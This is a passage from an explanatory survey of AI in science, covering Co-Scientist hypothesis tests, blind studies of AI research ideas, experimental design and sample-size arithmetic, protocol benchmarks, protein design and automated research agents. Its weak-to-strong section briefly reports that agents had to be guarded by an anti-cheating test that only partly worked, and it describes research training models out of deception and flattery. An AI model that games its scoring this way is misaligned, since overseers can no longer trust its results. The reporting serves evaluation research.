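Unlike the leukaemia tests, the liver study had a comparison group, though a very small one. Liver fibrosis is scarring caused by long-term injury, and doctors have few treatments for it. In *AI-Assisted Drug Re-Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis* (2025), Guan, Cui and colleagues asked Co-Scientist for testable hypotheses about epigenomic changes, which alter how cells use their genes without altering the DNA itself. The system suggested blocking histone deacetylases (HDACs), DNMT1 and BRD4, which are proteins that control such changes. For comparison, Gary Peltz, a Stanford professor and co-author of the study, chose two other epigenomic targets from the literature.

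The team tested inhibitors of all five targets in organoids, tiny cultures grown from human stem cells that reproduce much of the liver's structure. They added a protein that triggers scarring and measured how much collagen-producing tissue formed.

| Target | Chosen by | Result in organoids |
|---|---|---|
| HDAC | Co-Scientist | Vorinostat, an approved cancer drug, blocked fibrosis |
| BRD4 | Co-Scientist | All three inhibitors blocked fibrosis |
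| DNMT1 | Co-Scientist | No reduction, and toxic to the cells |
| EZH2 | Peltz | No reduction |
| SMARCA2/4 | Peltz | No reduction |

Two of the AI's three targets worked and neither of the scientist's did. With five targets, this could easily be luck. There are ten ways to pick which two of the five succeed, and in three of them both are the AI's, so chance alone would produce a result this favourable to Co-Scientist 30% of the time. Also, one person chose both of the human targets, and another specialist might have chosen better.

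The successes look sounder than the comparison. The signal that starts scarring changes how cells package their DNA (their chromatin). Vorinostat reduced these changes by 91% and promoted the regrowth of liver cells. But the team added each drug at the same time as the scarring signal, so the experiment tested prevention, whereas most patients already have scars by the time a doctor sees them. Dolan (2025) reports in *Google's AI co-scientist just solved a biological mystery* that Peltz's laboratory was collecting data on whether vorinostat reduces existing fibrosis.

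Researchers had tested vorinostat against liver fibrosis before. Peltz told Dolan that PubMed, the main index of medical papers, held more than 180,000 papers on liver fibrosis, of which seven mentioned vorinostat. Four of those were not about fibrosis and one listed the drug only in a data table, which left two studies that had tested it directly. Peltz had also narrowed the question considerably by naming both the epigenomic approach and the organoids in the single prompt. So the system found a neglected idea within an area that an expert had chosen. The idea still surprised Peltz, who was drafting a grant application on the same subject.

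### Gene transfer in bacteria

The antimicrobial-resistance case tested whether Co-Scientist could reach an answer that the researchers testing it already had. José Penadés and colleagues at Imperial College London study cf-PICIs, stretches of DNA that move between bacteria. Such mobile DNA helps bacteria evolve, which makes it important for antibiotic resistance. cf-PICIs depend on phages, viruses that infect bacteria and consist of a head full of DNA and a tail that injects it. A phage usually infects only one species or strain, yet identical cf-PICIs turn up in many species. After years of experiments, the group had found that cf-PICIs build only their own heads, then attach to the tails of many different phages, which carry them into new hosts.

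Gottweis, Penades and colleagues (2025) asked Co-Scientist about a mechanism of gene transfer that the researchers had confirmed but not yet published. *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer* reports that the system's top-ranked hypothesis matched that mechanism. The researchers also examined the next four hypotheses and found that some opened new lines of work in their laboratories. According to Dolan, other language models given the same question did not produce the right answer.

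The ranking worked as intended here, which makes this the best single piece of evidence for the tournament. But it is only one question, and the researchers picked it because they knew it had an answer. Imperial College London's *Google’s AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers* quotes Penadés saying that the team needed questions "that we had already explored ourselves". A question that experts have refined for ten years is much easier to answer than the vague puzzle they started with. Part of the answer was also in a 2023 paper from Penadés's group, which showed that these islands steal phage tails in order to spread. Co-Scientist added the idea that the tails could come from phages that infect other species.

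Reports that the system did ten years' work in days are misleading, because much of the ten years went into experiments that showed the mechanism was real, and the system did none of those. The system might have saved the group the time it spent pursuing other explanations, which could still be a great deal.

### What experts think of AI ideas

Laboratory cases are few, slow and chosen by the people involved. Controlled studies instead give experts many ideas without saying which came from a machine. In 2024, Si and colleagues at Stanford University ran a large blind study on seven topics in prompting, or instructing language models. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), an agent with access to relevant papers wrote 4,000 rough ideas for each topic and removed near-duplicates. A model then ranked the rest in a Swiss-system tournament, which repeatedly pairs entrants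 with similar records. The human experts wrote one idea each.

Expert reviewers rated the AI's ideas as more novel than the human ideas, at 5.64 against 4.84 on a ten-point scale. They rated the AI's ideas slightly less feasible, but that difference could be due to chance. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* points out that the study compared two whole processes. The AI's entries were selected from thousands of ideas, whereas each person submitted only one. That is a fair comparison for someone deciding whether to use such a system, since a machine can easily generate thousands of ideas. It is weaker evidence that a model's typical idea is more original than an expert's.

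The follow-up, *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), tested whether the ideas held up in experiments. The Stanford group recruited 43 expert researchers and randomly assigned each one an idea, 24 from the AI and 19 from people. Each researcher spent roughly 100 hours carrying out the idea. Then 58 reviewers wrote 181 blind reviews of the finished projects, and the group compared these with the scores the same ideas had received before the experiments.

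The AI's ideas fell significantly more in score than the human ideas on novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality. The AI's lead disappeared, and the human ideas scored higher on many measures. The group checked whether the people carrying out the projects had caused this. Those people had changed two or three experimental details per project but none of the core algorithms. In six of the AI projects they had dropped a planned evaluation by human judges, but this accounted for only a small part of the fall.

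The remaining explanation is that reviewers overrated the AI's ideas when they could only read them. Until a project is finished and has results, a reviewer can imagine that the method works, and language models are good at writing proposals that encourage this. Human experts also seem to discount their own weaker ideas before writing them down. That last point is a guess, but it would account for the pattern.

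If trained reviewers overrate AI ideas on paper, the model that ranks ideas in Co-Scientist's tournament probably does too, since it reads the same kind of text. Si and colleagues suggest training models to predict how an idea will turn out in practice, and using real outcomes to guide the next round of ideas. This would bring the tournament closer to Go, where the rules determine who wins.

### Studies from 2026

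The Stanford results come from two-year-old models and from one narrow field of computer science where a single researcher can finish a project in a few weeks. More recent studies use newer models, but most compare AI systems with each other.

*Debate as Reward* (2026) trains a model to generate ideas by rewarding those that do well in a debate among agents. The study collected 30 open questions from doctoral students in computer science, and experts who did not know the source of each idea rated its novelty, feasibility and effectiveness from 1 to 5. They rated the trained model's ideas as more novel and more feasible than those of the other automated methods. But more novel ideas tended to be rated less feasible, most clearly when a language model did the scoring.

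*The Alien Space of Science* (2026) tries to steer a model towards coherent research directions that researchers would be unlikely to think of. Ten paid raters with postgraduate degrees each reviewed four ideas, one from each of four methods. The new method scored highest on novelty and feasibility. It tied with Claude on overall quality at 4.025 out of 5, and Claude led on coherence and promise. Each of the 40 ideas had only one reader, so small differences between the methods aren't meaningful. Still, the tie suggests that a strong general model already produces ideas that readers find worthwhile without a special method.

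*Ideation Arena* (2026) also uses a tournament, but with domain experts as the judges. They compare pairs of ideas from 14 language models and five agent designs without knowing which system produced which idea. Comparing two ideas is easier than scoring one, and it doesn't require an agreed right answer. Because the tournament includes no human ideas, the resulting ranking can show which model a scientist should ask, but not whether asking a colleague would be better.

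*IdeaTaste* (2026) again compares models with people. Six models, four of them released in 2026, wrote proposals in several areas of research, and reviewers scored these alongside real papers from 2026 without knowing which were which. Besides applying the usual conference criteria, the reviewers rated feasibility and expected success and guessed whether an AI had written each document. This design addresses the problem that an idea no researcher has pursued may be poor, or may be good but untried. However, the newest models may have seen some of the 2026 papers during training, which could make their proposals resemble the field's own choices more than they otherwise would. The reviewers also still have to predict success from the written document, which is where the Stanford reviewers went wrong.

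### Useful ideas and new ideas

The case that AI hypotheses are already useful starts with vorinostat, an approved drug. Two relevant studies in a literature of 180,000 papers supported it, and one prompt brought it to the attention of a laboratory that could test it. It hardly matters whether such hypotheses are original. If a ranked list raises a laboratory's success rate from one experiment in ten to one in five, the laboratory needs half as many experiments for each success. When experiments are expensive, this is worth a great deal, even if every item on the list comes from published work. Drug repurposing also suits the method because a known drug usually has a known safety record.

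Researchers now use Co-Scientist beyond its first tests. Google DeepMind's *Accelerating discovery of liver disease mechanisms* (2026) describes how Filippo Menolascina uses it to look for drug combinations and to study why resmetirom, an approved liver treatment, helps only some patients. Google DeepMind also says that researchers from over 100 institutions helped to develop the system and that the drug company Daiichi Sankyo has previewed a version for businesses. These statements come from the company that sells the product, and a preview does not show that the product is beneficial. Peltz's account is better evidence because it includes experiments. He told Dolan that the output is most valuable to experts in the subject, because they can best assess it. A novice would have received the same three liver targets without knowing that DNMT1 inhibitors were more likely to cause problems,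 or how to test any of the targets.

Critics question how much the systems have added to knowledge. Olivier Elemento of Weill Cornell Medicine, in a commentary published alongside the *Nature* papers, wrote that the validated hypotheses from both Co-Scientist and Robin, a FutureHouse system that also analyses laboratory data, largely recombine facts already in the literature. Ars Technica's *Two AI-based science assistants succeed with drug-retargeting tasks* (2026) calls the hypotheses "largely straightforward" proposals that a particular drug will work for a particular disease. It adds that Google says its system will also work for physics, although both teams presented only biological data.

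The three cases support Elemento's view, since none required a concept new to biologists. The KIRA6 result applies a known inhibitor to a cancer in which nobody had tried it. The liver result applies known drugs to a known disease, in an area that the prompt specified. The bacterial result extends a published finding about phage tails to other species.

Most human hypotheses are arguably recombinations too. Peltz's two targets also came from the literature, and both failed. But it remains unclear whether these systems can propose something that the existing literature gives no reason to expect, which is rarer. The tournament may even work against such ideas, because a hypothesis that contradicts accepted findings is first reviewed against them and then has to win debates before a judge trained on them. Co-Scientist would probably rank many wrong ideas low for this reason, along with some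 right ones.

The published research that these systems recombine also leaves out most failed experiments, so Co-Scientist may propose a drug that other teams have already abandoned without publishing the results. Both teams' *Nature* papers list better access to negative and unpublished results among the priorities for the next phase of development.

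## Designing experiments

Experimental design means deciding what evidence to collect before collecting it. Suppose the biologist has picked one explanation to test, that compound X makes the yeast's membrane leak. The biologist has to decide what to vary (the dose of X) and what to measure (growth and a sign of leakage, such as a dye that enters only damaged cells). The experiment also needs controls to rule out other explanations for the result. Untreated cultures show normal growth, cultures given only the solvent show whether the solvent causes the damage, and cultures given a compound known to break membranes show whether the dye works.

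The biologist then decides how many cultures to grow and writes a protocol that specifies volumes, temperatures, times and the position of each culture on the plate. The outer wells dry out faster, so a biologist who puts every control at the edge may mistake a difference caused by evaporation for an effect of X.

AI systems design experiments differently depending on the goal. A statistical method can choose the trials when the biologist wants to improve a number, such as by finding the medium in which yeast grows fastest. To answer a question, such as why X slows growth, most recent systems use a language model to design the experiments.

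### Improving a number

Designing experiments is difficult because there are so many possible trials. Ding and colleagues mention a robotic chemist from 2020 that searched ten variables at once for a better photocatalyst, a material that uses light to drive a reaction. Testing every combination of just five values per variable would take 5^10, or about 9.8 million, experiments, which is nearly 280 years of work at 96 experiments a day.

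Bayesian optimisation avoids nearly all of these trials by using the results so far to choose the next one.

1. People choose the variables, the range of each, and the number to improve.
2. The laboratory tests a handful of settings spread across the ranges.
3. Software fits a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, to the results. For every untested setting, the model gives a predicted result μ and an uncertainty σ. It assumes that similar settings give similar results, so σ is small near settings that the laboratory has tested and grows with distance from them.
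4. The software scores every untested setting. One common score is μ + κσ, where κ is a number that sets how much an uncertain setting gains from its uncertainty.
5. The laboratory tests the setting with the highest score, adds the result to the data and returns to step 3, until the budget runs out or the gains stop.

For example, suppose the model predicts a growth rate of 0.40 doublings an hour at 30°C, with an uncertainty of 0.01, and 0.37 at 34°C, with an uncertainty of 0.04. With κ = 2, 30°C scores 0.42 and 34°C scores 0.45, so the software tests 34°C even though the predicted growth rate there is lower. With κ = 0.5, the scores are 0.405 and 0.39, so the software tests 30°C instead. If the measured rate at 34°C is 0.33, the predictions and uncertainty for nearby temperatures fall, and the search moves elsewhere.

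Another common score, expected improvement, does not use κ. It is the average amount by which a trial would beat the best result so far, counting a worse result as zero. In this example it is about 0.004 for 30°C and 0.005 for 34°C, so it also slightly favours the untested setting.

Yeast cultures take a day to grow and a plate holds 96 of them, so testing one setting at a time would waste most of the plate. But the 96 settings with the highest scores would probably be similar. A simple remedy is to pick the top setting, pretend its result matched the prediction, and refit the model. This lowers the uncertainty near that setting, so the next pick tends to fall somewhere else. The software repeats this until the plate is full.

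Given the results so far, a language model can also propose the next batch of conditions and give a reason for each. Because it has learned from published chemistry, it may suggest an ingredient that nobody listed, whereas Bayesian optimisation only searches the variables that people chose in step 1. But the language model does not calculate an uncertainty for each setting unless it has a tool that does, and the same request may produce different batches. One sensible arrangement is for the language model to suggest variables and ranges and the statistical method to search them.

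Neither approach explains why its best result worked. The best of several hundred trials probably also owes something to chance, so the laboratory should repeat it before relying on it. If the goal is to make good beer, the medium that gives the fastest growth may be a poor choice.

### Settling a question

To settle a question, the biologist needs an experiment whose result depends on which explanation is true. Measuring growth at five doses of X can't settle it, because X would slow growth whether it broke the membrane, blocked an enzyme or bound the cells' iron. Adding iron to some of the cultures is more informative. Growth should recover if X works by binding iron, but there is no reason to expect that under the other two explanations.

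*Scientists build an AI that can propose experiments, run them and learn*, from The Brighter Side of News, describes a system that designs experiments of this kind on real yeast, built by a team at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden. Software searched about 60,000 recorded facts about yeast for logical rules and combined the rules with measurements of the cells' small molecules to produce 1,933 hypotheses about 16 amino acids. The researchers chose hypotheses about five of the amino acids. A language model then helped design the tests within the laboratory's practical limits and translated the plans into instructions for robots, which carried out much of the work.

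Many of the tests were for interactions, in which two treatments together have a larger or smaller effect than expected from their separate effects. Testing for an interaction takes four groups of cultures: one with neither treatment, one for each treatment alone, and one with both. For example, if caffeine alone cut growth to 60% of normal and arginine alone cut it to 90%, independent effects would combine to leave 0.6 × 0.9, or 54%. The Chalmers team found that caffeine and arginine together inhibited growth more than expected from their separate effects.

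Two other results show why it matters what an experiment measures and which data the system keeps. The glutamate hypothesis was that glutamate would build up inside the cells and make them more sensitive to a chemical called spermine. The cells did become more sensitive, but glutamate did not build up, so the proposed mechanism was probably wrong. Growth measurements alone would have seemed to confirm the hypothesis. Later, the system proposed that another amino acid, proline, protects yeast against formic acid. Its database already held the relevant measurements, because the team had used proline as a control in an earlier experiment. Those measurements contradicted the hypothesis, so the system gave the new experiment a lower priority.

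The hypotheses were simple, about single chemicals and growth, and the team had set the system's scope and safety limits. An experiment on ageing, for example, would have to deal with slower outcomes and many more rival explanations.

### How many samples

The number of cultures a test needs depends on the size of the effect it has to detect. Statisticians write this size as d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread among cultures given the same treatment). With n cultures in each group, the measured difference has a standard error of √(2/n) standard deviations.

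By the usual convention, a difference is statistically significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, which chance alone produces 5% of the time. If the true effect were exactly 1.96 standard errors, about half of all experiments would miss it through bad luck. Another 0.84 standard errors brings the share that detect it, known as the power, to 80%. So d must equal (1.96 + 0.84) × √(2/n), and rearranging gives:

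n per group = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

Each group needs 15.68 / d² cultures, where d is the effect size. That is 63 cultures for a medium-sized effect (d = 0.5) and 392 for a small one (d = 0.2). Comparing five doses with the control instead of one creates five chances of a false positive. The simplest correction replaces the critical value 1.96 with 2.58, which raises the group size for a medium-sized effect from 63 to 94.

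In the imagined study of compound X, the biologist grows six cultures per group. By the same formula, the study could reliably detect only effects of about 1.6 standard deviations or more. An exact calculation for such small groups puts the minimum at about 1.8. If the true effect were 0.5 standard deviations, the study would detect it only about 14% of the time.

A null result from such a study therefore tells the biologist very little. Suppose the biologist initially thinks X is equally likely to have no effect or an effect of 0.5. A study with six cultures per group gives a null result 95% of the time if X does nothing and 86% of the time if the effect is real. After a null result, the probability that X does nothing rises from 50% to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.86), or 52%. With 63 cultures per group, it would rise to 83%. The agents in the shadow evaluation by Kirgis and colleagues also ran underpowered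 tests, with too few samples to reliably detect the effect in question.

An agent that can run code can do this arithmetic easily. The hard parts are choosing d, the smallest effect that would still matter, and counting only independent samples. Sixty-three cultures grown from one starter flask share whatever was odd about that flask, so for many purposes they are closer to one sample than to 63.

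### Tests of protocol writing

Most tests of laboratory planning ask a model to repair a protocol. LAB-Bench, a set of biology tasks that FutureHouse released in 2024, includes multiple-choice questions in which an expert changes one step of a working protocol, such as an incubation temperature, describes the failed result and asks what went wrong. Models have since come near the maximum score on parts of LAB-Bench. They have also passed the human score on its questions about molecular cloning (copying a piece of DNA into a carrier that cells can reproduce), although the human comparison had weaknesses.

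*LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) has more realistic tasks than LAB-Bench. Its 125 new protocol questions use longer protocols, sometimes inside a PDF, and the model must name the error without a list of options. For the cloning questions, the model must now write a complete plan, including every enzyme and piece of DNA, in a fixed format that a verifier can simulate step by step. Across the task types that both benchmarks cover, models scored 26 to 46 percentage points lower on LABBench2 than on LAB-Bench.

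Models often made mistakes when copying DNA sequences. A cloning plan may involve a sequence of 3,000 letters or more, and one wrong letter can ruin it. Scores rose substantially when the models could use tools such as code, but were very poor when the models first had to find the sequence in a database, as a biologist often would. Laurent and colleagues tested models from late 2025, such as GPT-5.2 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, so current models probably do better. The test has only 14 cloning scenarios, so each one changes the score by about seven points.

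OpenAI has built harder tests from protocols that are not online. For one test, biologists wrote out 52 protocols they had used and added three realistic mistakes to each, such as a poor way of breaking up a sample. This measures the practical knowledge that published methods leave out. In another, Labwork Bench, models predict how a change to a real protocol would affect the result. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), GPT-Rosalind-5.5, a model trained further on biology, scored 63.2%, compared with 55.8% for the general model it came from. Because the data are private, the model is unlikely to have seen the answers, but outsiders can't check the questions.

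Repairing a protocol is easier than writing one. In LABBench2, the model is told that the protocol failed and that it should name one important error, whereas a biologist's own draft may contain any number of errors, or none. The Vals Science Index comes closer to real experimental design because models must run experiments to work out how a simulated system behaves. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra set a new high on it. But a simulation leaves out most of the reasons plans fail in a real lab.

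### Designing the thing to be tested

Sometimes the scientist also has to design the object that goes into the experiment. In November 2026 OpenAI released laboratory results for proteins designed with GPT-6.2, a general-purpose language model. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, so designing one means finding a useful shape and then a sequence that will fold into it. The goal was to design minibinders, small proteins that attach to a chosen spot on another protein and might, for example, block a signal that helps a cancer.

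People chose five target proteins and marked where a minibinder should attach to each. GPT-6.2 wrote code that generated the shapes, and SolubleMPNN, a specialised model, proposed the sequences. Other specialised software predicted whether each would fold as intended, which helped the team choose which proteins to make. OpenAI's research partner Onava then tested 322 candidates in the laboratory. Infobae's *OpenAI afirmó que GPT-6 diseñó proteínas que se unieron a cinco objetivos* (2026) reports the results of this and the other laboratory experiments.

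| What GPT-6.2 designed | Tested | Bound to the target |
|---|---|---|
| Shapes of new minibinders, five targets | 322 | 35 (10.9%) |
| Sequences for known minibinders, target MDM2 | 88 | 75 (85%) |
| Sequences for known minibinders, target VEGF-A | 42 | 26 (62%) |
| Sequences for known minibinders, target PD-1 | 59 | 8 (14%) |
| Sequences for three new shapes | 107 | 14 (13%) |
| Binding loops of small antibodies, target IL-4Rα | 182 | 128 (70%) |

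Of the 35 successes, 18 were for IL-17A, a protein involved in inflammation, and one was for TrkA. The higher rates in the table come from tasks that started with a protein known to bind, so much of the design work was already done.

OpenAI acknowledges that the original study of RFdiffusion, a specialised model for generating protein shapes, reported higher success rates than its own study did. The two studies may have used different filters for candidates and different definitions of binding, so the comparison is weak evidence about which model is better. A fair test would put shapes from both models through the same filter and the same laboratory. Martin Pačesa, a structural biologist at the University of Zurich, expects specialised models to remain better at most individual tasks, according to Kasanmascheff in *OpenAI: GPT-6.2 AI Helped Design Proteins That Bound to Targets*.

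The main advantage of general models may be that scientists can instruct them in words. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reports that an internal model almost perfectly followed instructions about how many coils or strands each minibinder should have. Specialised models often need new software or more training to follow a new kind of instruction. But general models do not design every molecule well. OpenAI also tested GPT-Rosalind-5.5 on designing DNA that attaches to particular proteins, and the model fell well short of OpenAI's threshold of beating a free specialised tool 80% of the time.

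UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of its protein designs bound to targets* reports that some scientists suspect language models partly reproduce proteins from their training data. OpenAI responds that, for one new shape, GPT-6.2 proposed two sequences that differed at 44 positions, and both showed signs of binding. This makes simple copying unlikely in that case, though the model could still depend heavily on patterns from known proteins.

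Binding is also only a first requirement. Naughton explains in *How to Design Antibodies* that binder designers often count a design as successful if it binds half the target at a concentration below one micromolar. Drugs typically bind at least a thousand times more tightly. A protein can also attach to its target without changing what the target does. To find out whether any of the 35 could become a medicine, scientists would have to design further experiments on how stable the proteins are, what else they attach to and what they do to living cells.

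## Writing and running computational experiments

AI has taken over more of the work of writing and running computational experiments than of any other stage of research. When an experiment is a program, such as one that trains a small language model or simulates a chip, an agent can write it, run it, read the result and try something else entirely on a computer. A newly designed protein, by contrast, has to be tested in a laboratory before anyone knows whether it binds.

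### One run from start to finish

The agent measures a starting score, writes code, runs it and reads the error message or the new score. It then revises the code and runs it again, keeping the best version so far, until the time or money runs out.

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) includes a log of one such run. The benchmark tests post-training, which turns a base model, which only continues a text, into an assistant that follows instructions. In this run, Claude Opus 4.5 had ten hours and one H100, a processor widely used for AI, to improve Google's small Gemma-3-4B model on HumanEval, a set of short Python programming problems.

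The base model solved none of the 20 problems the agent first tested it on. The agent found a public set of programming exercises, wrote a filter to remove any that matched HumanEval's functions, and started training on 203,178 examples. The job hit a time limit after nearly six hours, when it was 38% done. The agent cut the training set to 20,000 examples and finished the job, but the trained Gemma model would not load because a configuration file was missing. The agent identified the file, downloaded it and measured a score of 28.7%. With 48 minutes left, it trained again on 30,000 examples and reached 37.3%. The run cost $4.62 in model use.

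The agent fixed every technical fault alone, much as the agents in the shadow evaluation by Kirgis and colleagues did all the engineering without help. It planned less well, starting a job that needed almost 15 hours on a ten-hour budget. An experienced person would probably have timed a few hundred examples first.

### Searching along several branches

An agent that only ever revises its latest version can spend its whole budget polishing a mediocre idea. Many systems therefore keep an archive of scored versions and branch from several of them. Ganesan (2026), in *Infinity Machine*, describes a system of this kind, which one person ran from a laptop and a cloud account. In each round it picks earlier versions to build on, at random, with a chance proportional to:

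σ(10(s − m)) / (1 + c)

Here s is a version's score between 0 and 1, m is the average of the top three scores, and c is the number of times agents have already built on that version. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.

Suppose the archive holds three versions with scores of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and agents have built on the leader three times and never on the others. The formula gives 0.18, 0.50 and 0.27, so the system picks the leader 19% of the time, the runner-up 53% and the third version 28%. Before any agent had built on the leader, the system would have picked it 49% of the time. A fresh agent then takes the chosen version, works on it for up to an hour and returns a new version with a notebook.

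The branches can also share what they learn. *AutoScientists* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026) usually runs three agents that propose experiments and six that carry them out. The agents criticise one another's proposals before running them, and they log failures where every team can read them. If a gain is small enough to be noise, they repeat the run with a new seed, the number that fixes a program's random choices. When a team stops making progress, the agents regroup around other directions.

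Gao and colleagues compared AutoScientists with Autoresearch, in which a single agent improves one program, using the same model for both. In training a small language model, AutoScientists needed 34 experiments to reach a result that took Autoresearch 65. When both systems continued from AutoScientists' best version, AutoScientists found seven more improvements and Autoresearch found none in 100 experiments. On 24 biomedical machine-learning tasks, AutoScientists ranked on average at the 74th percentile of the human leaderboards, and Autoresearch at the 66th. This difference is less certain because the standard errors were 6 and 7 points.

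### What the verifier makes possible

Most attempts in such a search fail to improve on the starting version. Of the 104 agent runs Ganesan counted on fourteen problems, 39 beat the version they started from, 58 matched it, two did worse and five produced nothing valid. The failures hardly matter, because each run costs only about $1.64 in model use and a verifier picks out the successes automatically. A biologist with 104 untested ideas about yeast would have to test them in the laboratory, which would take a day or more per batch.

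Verifiers also keep a model's mistakes out of the result. Ding and colleagues point to FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, two Google DeepMind systems in which a language model proposes programs and software runs and scores them. Even if nearly all of the model's proposals are wrong, the program selected by this scoring will still be good. Co-Scientist's tournament lacks this protection.

In October 2026 Infinity Machine used exact verifiers to improve on published results for four open problems in quantum information. The work took six days and about $180 of model use across all its problems. One problem was to find the smallest circuit that prepares a certain error-protected quantum state. The best published circuits had 44 gates in eight layers or 45 gates in seven. An agent rewrote the search in a faster programming language, changed the quantity it was minimising and found a circuit with 44 gates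 in six layers. On several other problems, where earlier researchers had already searched hard, the agents only reproduced the record.

Ganesan, who ran the system, chose the question for each of the fourteen problems, wrote the verifier, and updated the notes between sessions with a list of what the agents had already tried. In three later runs, an agent chose the problem and wrote the verifier as well, and all three runs tied the existing record.

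### What the benchmarks measure

Five benchmarks cover most of the work in this stage.

| Benchmark | What the agent does | Basis of the score |
|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench | Reruns the code and data of published studies | Whether it reproduces the results |
| MLE-bench | Enters 75 past data-science competitions | The competitions' metrics and human leaderboards |
| RE-Bench | Solves seven machine-learning engineering problems | Comparison with human experts under time limits |
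| PaperBench | Replicates machine-learning papers | 8,316 small items, which a language model marks |
| PostTrainBench | Post-trains four small models for seven tests | The trained models' test scores |

CORE-Bench shows the fastest progress. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, AI systems reproduced roughly 20% of its studies in 2024 and saturated the benchmark fifteen months later. Part of the final jump came from a better scaffold. Princeton University's results page *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* lists that model at 42.2% on the hardest level with the benchmark team's own scaffold. Another page, *Claude Code*, lists it at 77.8% with Anthropic's coding agent. The team then corrected some grading errors by hand and, according to *CORE-Bench Hard*, declared the benchmark solved, an announcement that *Insights* dates to 3 December 2025.

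Replicating a paper is harder than rerunning its code. In 2025 OpenAI reported that the best agent it tested on PaperBench, a replication benchmark, used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and scored 21.0%. The Decoder's *AI struggles to match human researchers in paper replication test* reports that eight doctoral students reached 41.4% after 48 hours. The students attempted only some of the papers, so the two scores are not strictly comparable, and the models tested are now about two years old.

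PostTrainBench's overall score is an average that gives more weight to the hardest tests. In March 2026, the best agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, raised this score from 7.5% for the untrained models to 23.2%, while the developers' own finished versions of those models scored 51.1%. The agent's gain looks smaller given that the untrained models scored 18.1% when Rank and colleagues simply put a few worked examples in the prompt.

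By November, agents had closed much more of the gap. *TrainExplorer* (2026) gives results for one of the four small models, Qwen3-4B. An agent using GPT-5.6 Sol trained it to a score of 36.5%, compared with 44.8% for the official version. That is 79% of the distance from the untrained model to the official one. The best agent in March covered 36%, though that figure averages all four models. The agent beat the official version on calling functions, by 93.5% to 84.0%, but lost on creative writing, by 13.6% to 49.2%. Function calls are either right or wrong, which makes them easy to improve by trial and error. The comparison favours the agents in one respect, because they trained a separate model for each test, whereas the developers wanted one model good at everything.

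Anthropic runs a narrower test on each model it releases. It gives Claude code that trains a small AI model and asks for the fastest version that still passes the same correctness checks. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code 4 times faster. A 52-fold gain is far more than one would expect from a day's work, though a person with a month might do much better than 4 times.

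### Weak-to-strong supervision

In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which agents worked on an open research problem called weak-to-strong supervision. Researchers train a strong model on labels from a weaker one and measure how much of its full ability the strong model shows. People may one day have to supervise AI systems that are better than they are at a task, and this is a small version of that problem.

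Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used two small open models, with the stronger about eight times the size of the weaker. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred. The weak model labelled the training examples, sometimes wrongly, and the strong model had to learn from those labels. The floor was the weak model's own accuracy, and the ceiling was the strong model's accuracy after training on correct labels. The score was the share of the gap between them that a method recovered:

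gap recovered = (accuracy − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods, and the best of these recovered 0.23 of the gap between the floor and the ceiling. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 0.97 of it within five days, using 800 hours of agent time and about $18,000 in computing and model use. If the floor were 60% and the ceiling 80%, for example, those scores would correspond to results of 64.6% and 79.4%.

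Each agent worked in its own isolated computing environment and sent its predictions to a server, which scored them against the correct answers. The agents shared findings on a forum and copied one another's code. One of their simpler methods scored 0.68. It trained the strong model first on the half of the examples where the weak model was most confident, then on all of them with smaller adjustments. Another scored 0.78 by estimating when the weak model was likely to be wrong and combining the weak model's label with the strong model's guess.

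Wen and colleagues let the agents organise their own work. In development runs, agents given a fixed sequence of steps had done worse because they took untested ideas straight into full training, whereas agents without one first tried an experiment that needed little compute. By contrast, *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) lists several systems that raised their PostTrainBench scores by adding structure, such as separate workflows for planning, preparing data, training and evaluation. The best amount of structure probably depends on the task and on how well the model plans.

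People chose the problem, the models, the data and the scoring metric. They also supplied the four published methods as working code and gave each agent a different, loosely worded starting direction. Without those directions, the agents converged on a few ideas, made slower progress and finished with a lower score. People also built a test meant to prevent the agents from cheating, which took substantial effort and only partly worked, so Anthropic understates their role when it calls direction-setting the only meaningful one.

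The comparison with people is also uneven. The researchers spent a week tuning existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones and submit as many attempts as they liked to the test that produced the final score. The gap between 0.23 and 0.97 is too large to be luck, but the agents' methods could still depend on quirks of the data. To check, the team tried two of the methods on mathematics and coding tasks, changing only their settings. The best one worked on both, while the other worked on mathematics but failed on code.

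The team then applied the method that had scored 0.78 to Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. It improved the result by half a point, which was within the noise. Wen and colleagues suspect that their way of reading the model's preferences was too crude. They may be right, but nobody has shown that the 0.97 result carries over to a model as large as those companies sell.

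A follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), tested transfer more thoroughly. Teams of five agents trained small models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and flattery. The score for each behaviour was the geometric mean of the gains on three to five benchmarks, so a method that made no progress on one benchmark scored zero overall. For all ten behaviours, the best-scoring methods also improved results on a benchmark the agents never saw. The methods chosen for further testing kept their gains on models up to 4.7 times larger.

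Twenty-eight safety researchers each had up to eight hours to propose a method. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven behaviours for which people had submitted one. But the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' figure was the best of about 150 attempts, so Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison. They also note that an agent's model use cost about $4 an hour, while a researcher cost $150.

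### Exploiting the score

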